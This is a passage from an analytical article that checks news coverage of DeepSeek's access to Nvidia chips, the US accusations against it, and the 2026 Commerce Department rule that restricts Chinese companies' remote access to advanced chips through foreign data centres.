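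The headline is less careful than the text because it attributes to the official the claim that DeepSeek evaded export controls, which the official had declined to confirm. The Japan Times and Air Freight News both ran the same headline, *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*, so it probably came from Reuters. Reuters also paraphrased the official as saying that DeepSeek was "employing workarounds" to get advanced chips, which gives the headline some support, but a workaround can be legal, as renting was. The headline would have been accurate if it had said "sought to evade".

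Other outlets lost more of the detail. NDTV ran the story under an AI-generated summary stating that DeepSeek "uses" shell companies to access restricted chips. GMX's *DeepSeek aids China's military and intelligence operations* went further, stating that DeepSeek was bypassing the restrictions by ordering H100s through shell companies. This combines the official's remarks about H100s and shell companies into an accusation the official did not make in the Reuters story.

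### Later reporting on DeepSeek

The official told Reuters that the State Department had "nothing to announce at this time" about new controls or sanctions on DeepSeek. There is no firmly sourced chip or AI story by Martina after this one, though other Reuters reporters continued to cover DeepSeek.

Congress looked more closely at the chips Nvidia had sold legally. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department that H20s, another chip Nvidia had cut down for China, had "directly enabled" DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. On 28 January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that, according to Moolenaar, the documents showed Nvidia had given DeepSeek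 extensive technical help. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia helped DeepSeek get the most out of H800s. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, which supports half of Nvidia's answer to Martina and Nellis, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also used H100s.

The letter is less useful on whether DeepSeek aided the Chinese military. The documents cover 2024, and Moolenaar acknowledged that there was then no public sign that the military was using DeepSeek's technology. He wrote that Nvidia had treated the company as "a legitimate commercial partner". In the same story, Reuters cited its 2025 report that "U.S. officials" believed DeepSeek was aiding the military, although the only official it quoted on that in 2025 was the State Department official. Moolenaar's claim of military use is separate evidence only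 if he relied on something other than that official's account.

A more serious accusation about chips came in February 2026. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, by Holland and Alper, quoted a senior Trump administration official who said DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would mean that banned hardware had entered China. The official would not say how the government knew this and did not explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The source was again one unnamed official, and this time Reuters cited no other sources on the chips. The credit line names Holland, Alper and two editors, so there is no sign that Martina worked on the story.

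In April, Satter (2026) reported that the State Department had ordered a worldwide effort to draw attention to Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, that it accused of stealing from American AI labs. The alleged method was distillation, or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Reuters had seen the diplomatic cable, so the report is strong evidence of the department's position, but not that the accusation is true. If it is true, distillation would help explain DeepSeek's low costs even if the company did not have a large stock of banned chips.

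The same month, DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips, according to the South China Morning Post. The announcement doesn't settle the dispute over Blackwells, since a company can train a model on one maker's chips and run it on another's.

### The withheld listing and the rule on remote access

According to a June 2026 report, US officials had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List but were holding the decision back. If that is right, the government took the case against the company seriously enough to prepare a penalty and then postponed it, much as Martina's sources had described with the Huawei rules in 2023. Under the law as Reuters had explained it, the delay also left DeepSeek free to rent American chips abroad, which it could not have done once on a trade blacklist.

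By then, the US was allowing some chip sales to Chinese companies while restricting others. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July that Washington had approved a unit of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and two other firms to buy advanced AI chips, although a Commerce official told Congress that "very few" of Nvidia's powerful H200s had reached China. Freifeld (2026) had reported on 31 May, in *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, that the government was moving to stop supplies to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

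In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau extended its controls to rented computing power, with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of the department's measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips at a little under 16,000 units each, and the rule adds linked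 data centres together. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

DeepSeek falls under this rule because it is based in Hangzhou, whether or not Washington adds it to the Entity List. It could still rent smaller amounts of computing power.

There is little reason to credit the 2025 story with the change. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House passed it. The more immediate background was the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the rule after scrutiny of his ties to a former head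 of Megaspeed. Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, the month of the DeepSeek story. Tang did not connect Megaspeed with DeepSeek.

Nvidia had begun to act before the rule came out. It had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

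Commerce may also have delayed restricting chip exports to Megaspeed for the sake of relations with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department had acted late, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce said in its announcement of the November rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

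The rule may also reopen the question of whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that it includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of past data-centre arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access. Reuters had described such access as generally allowed, and Lawler had argued for a new law on the grounds that controls on physical exports did not cover it. If the department now takes a stricter view of the old rules, some rentals that looked lawful in June 2025 could be disputed.
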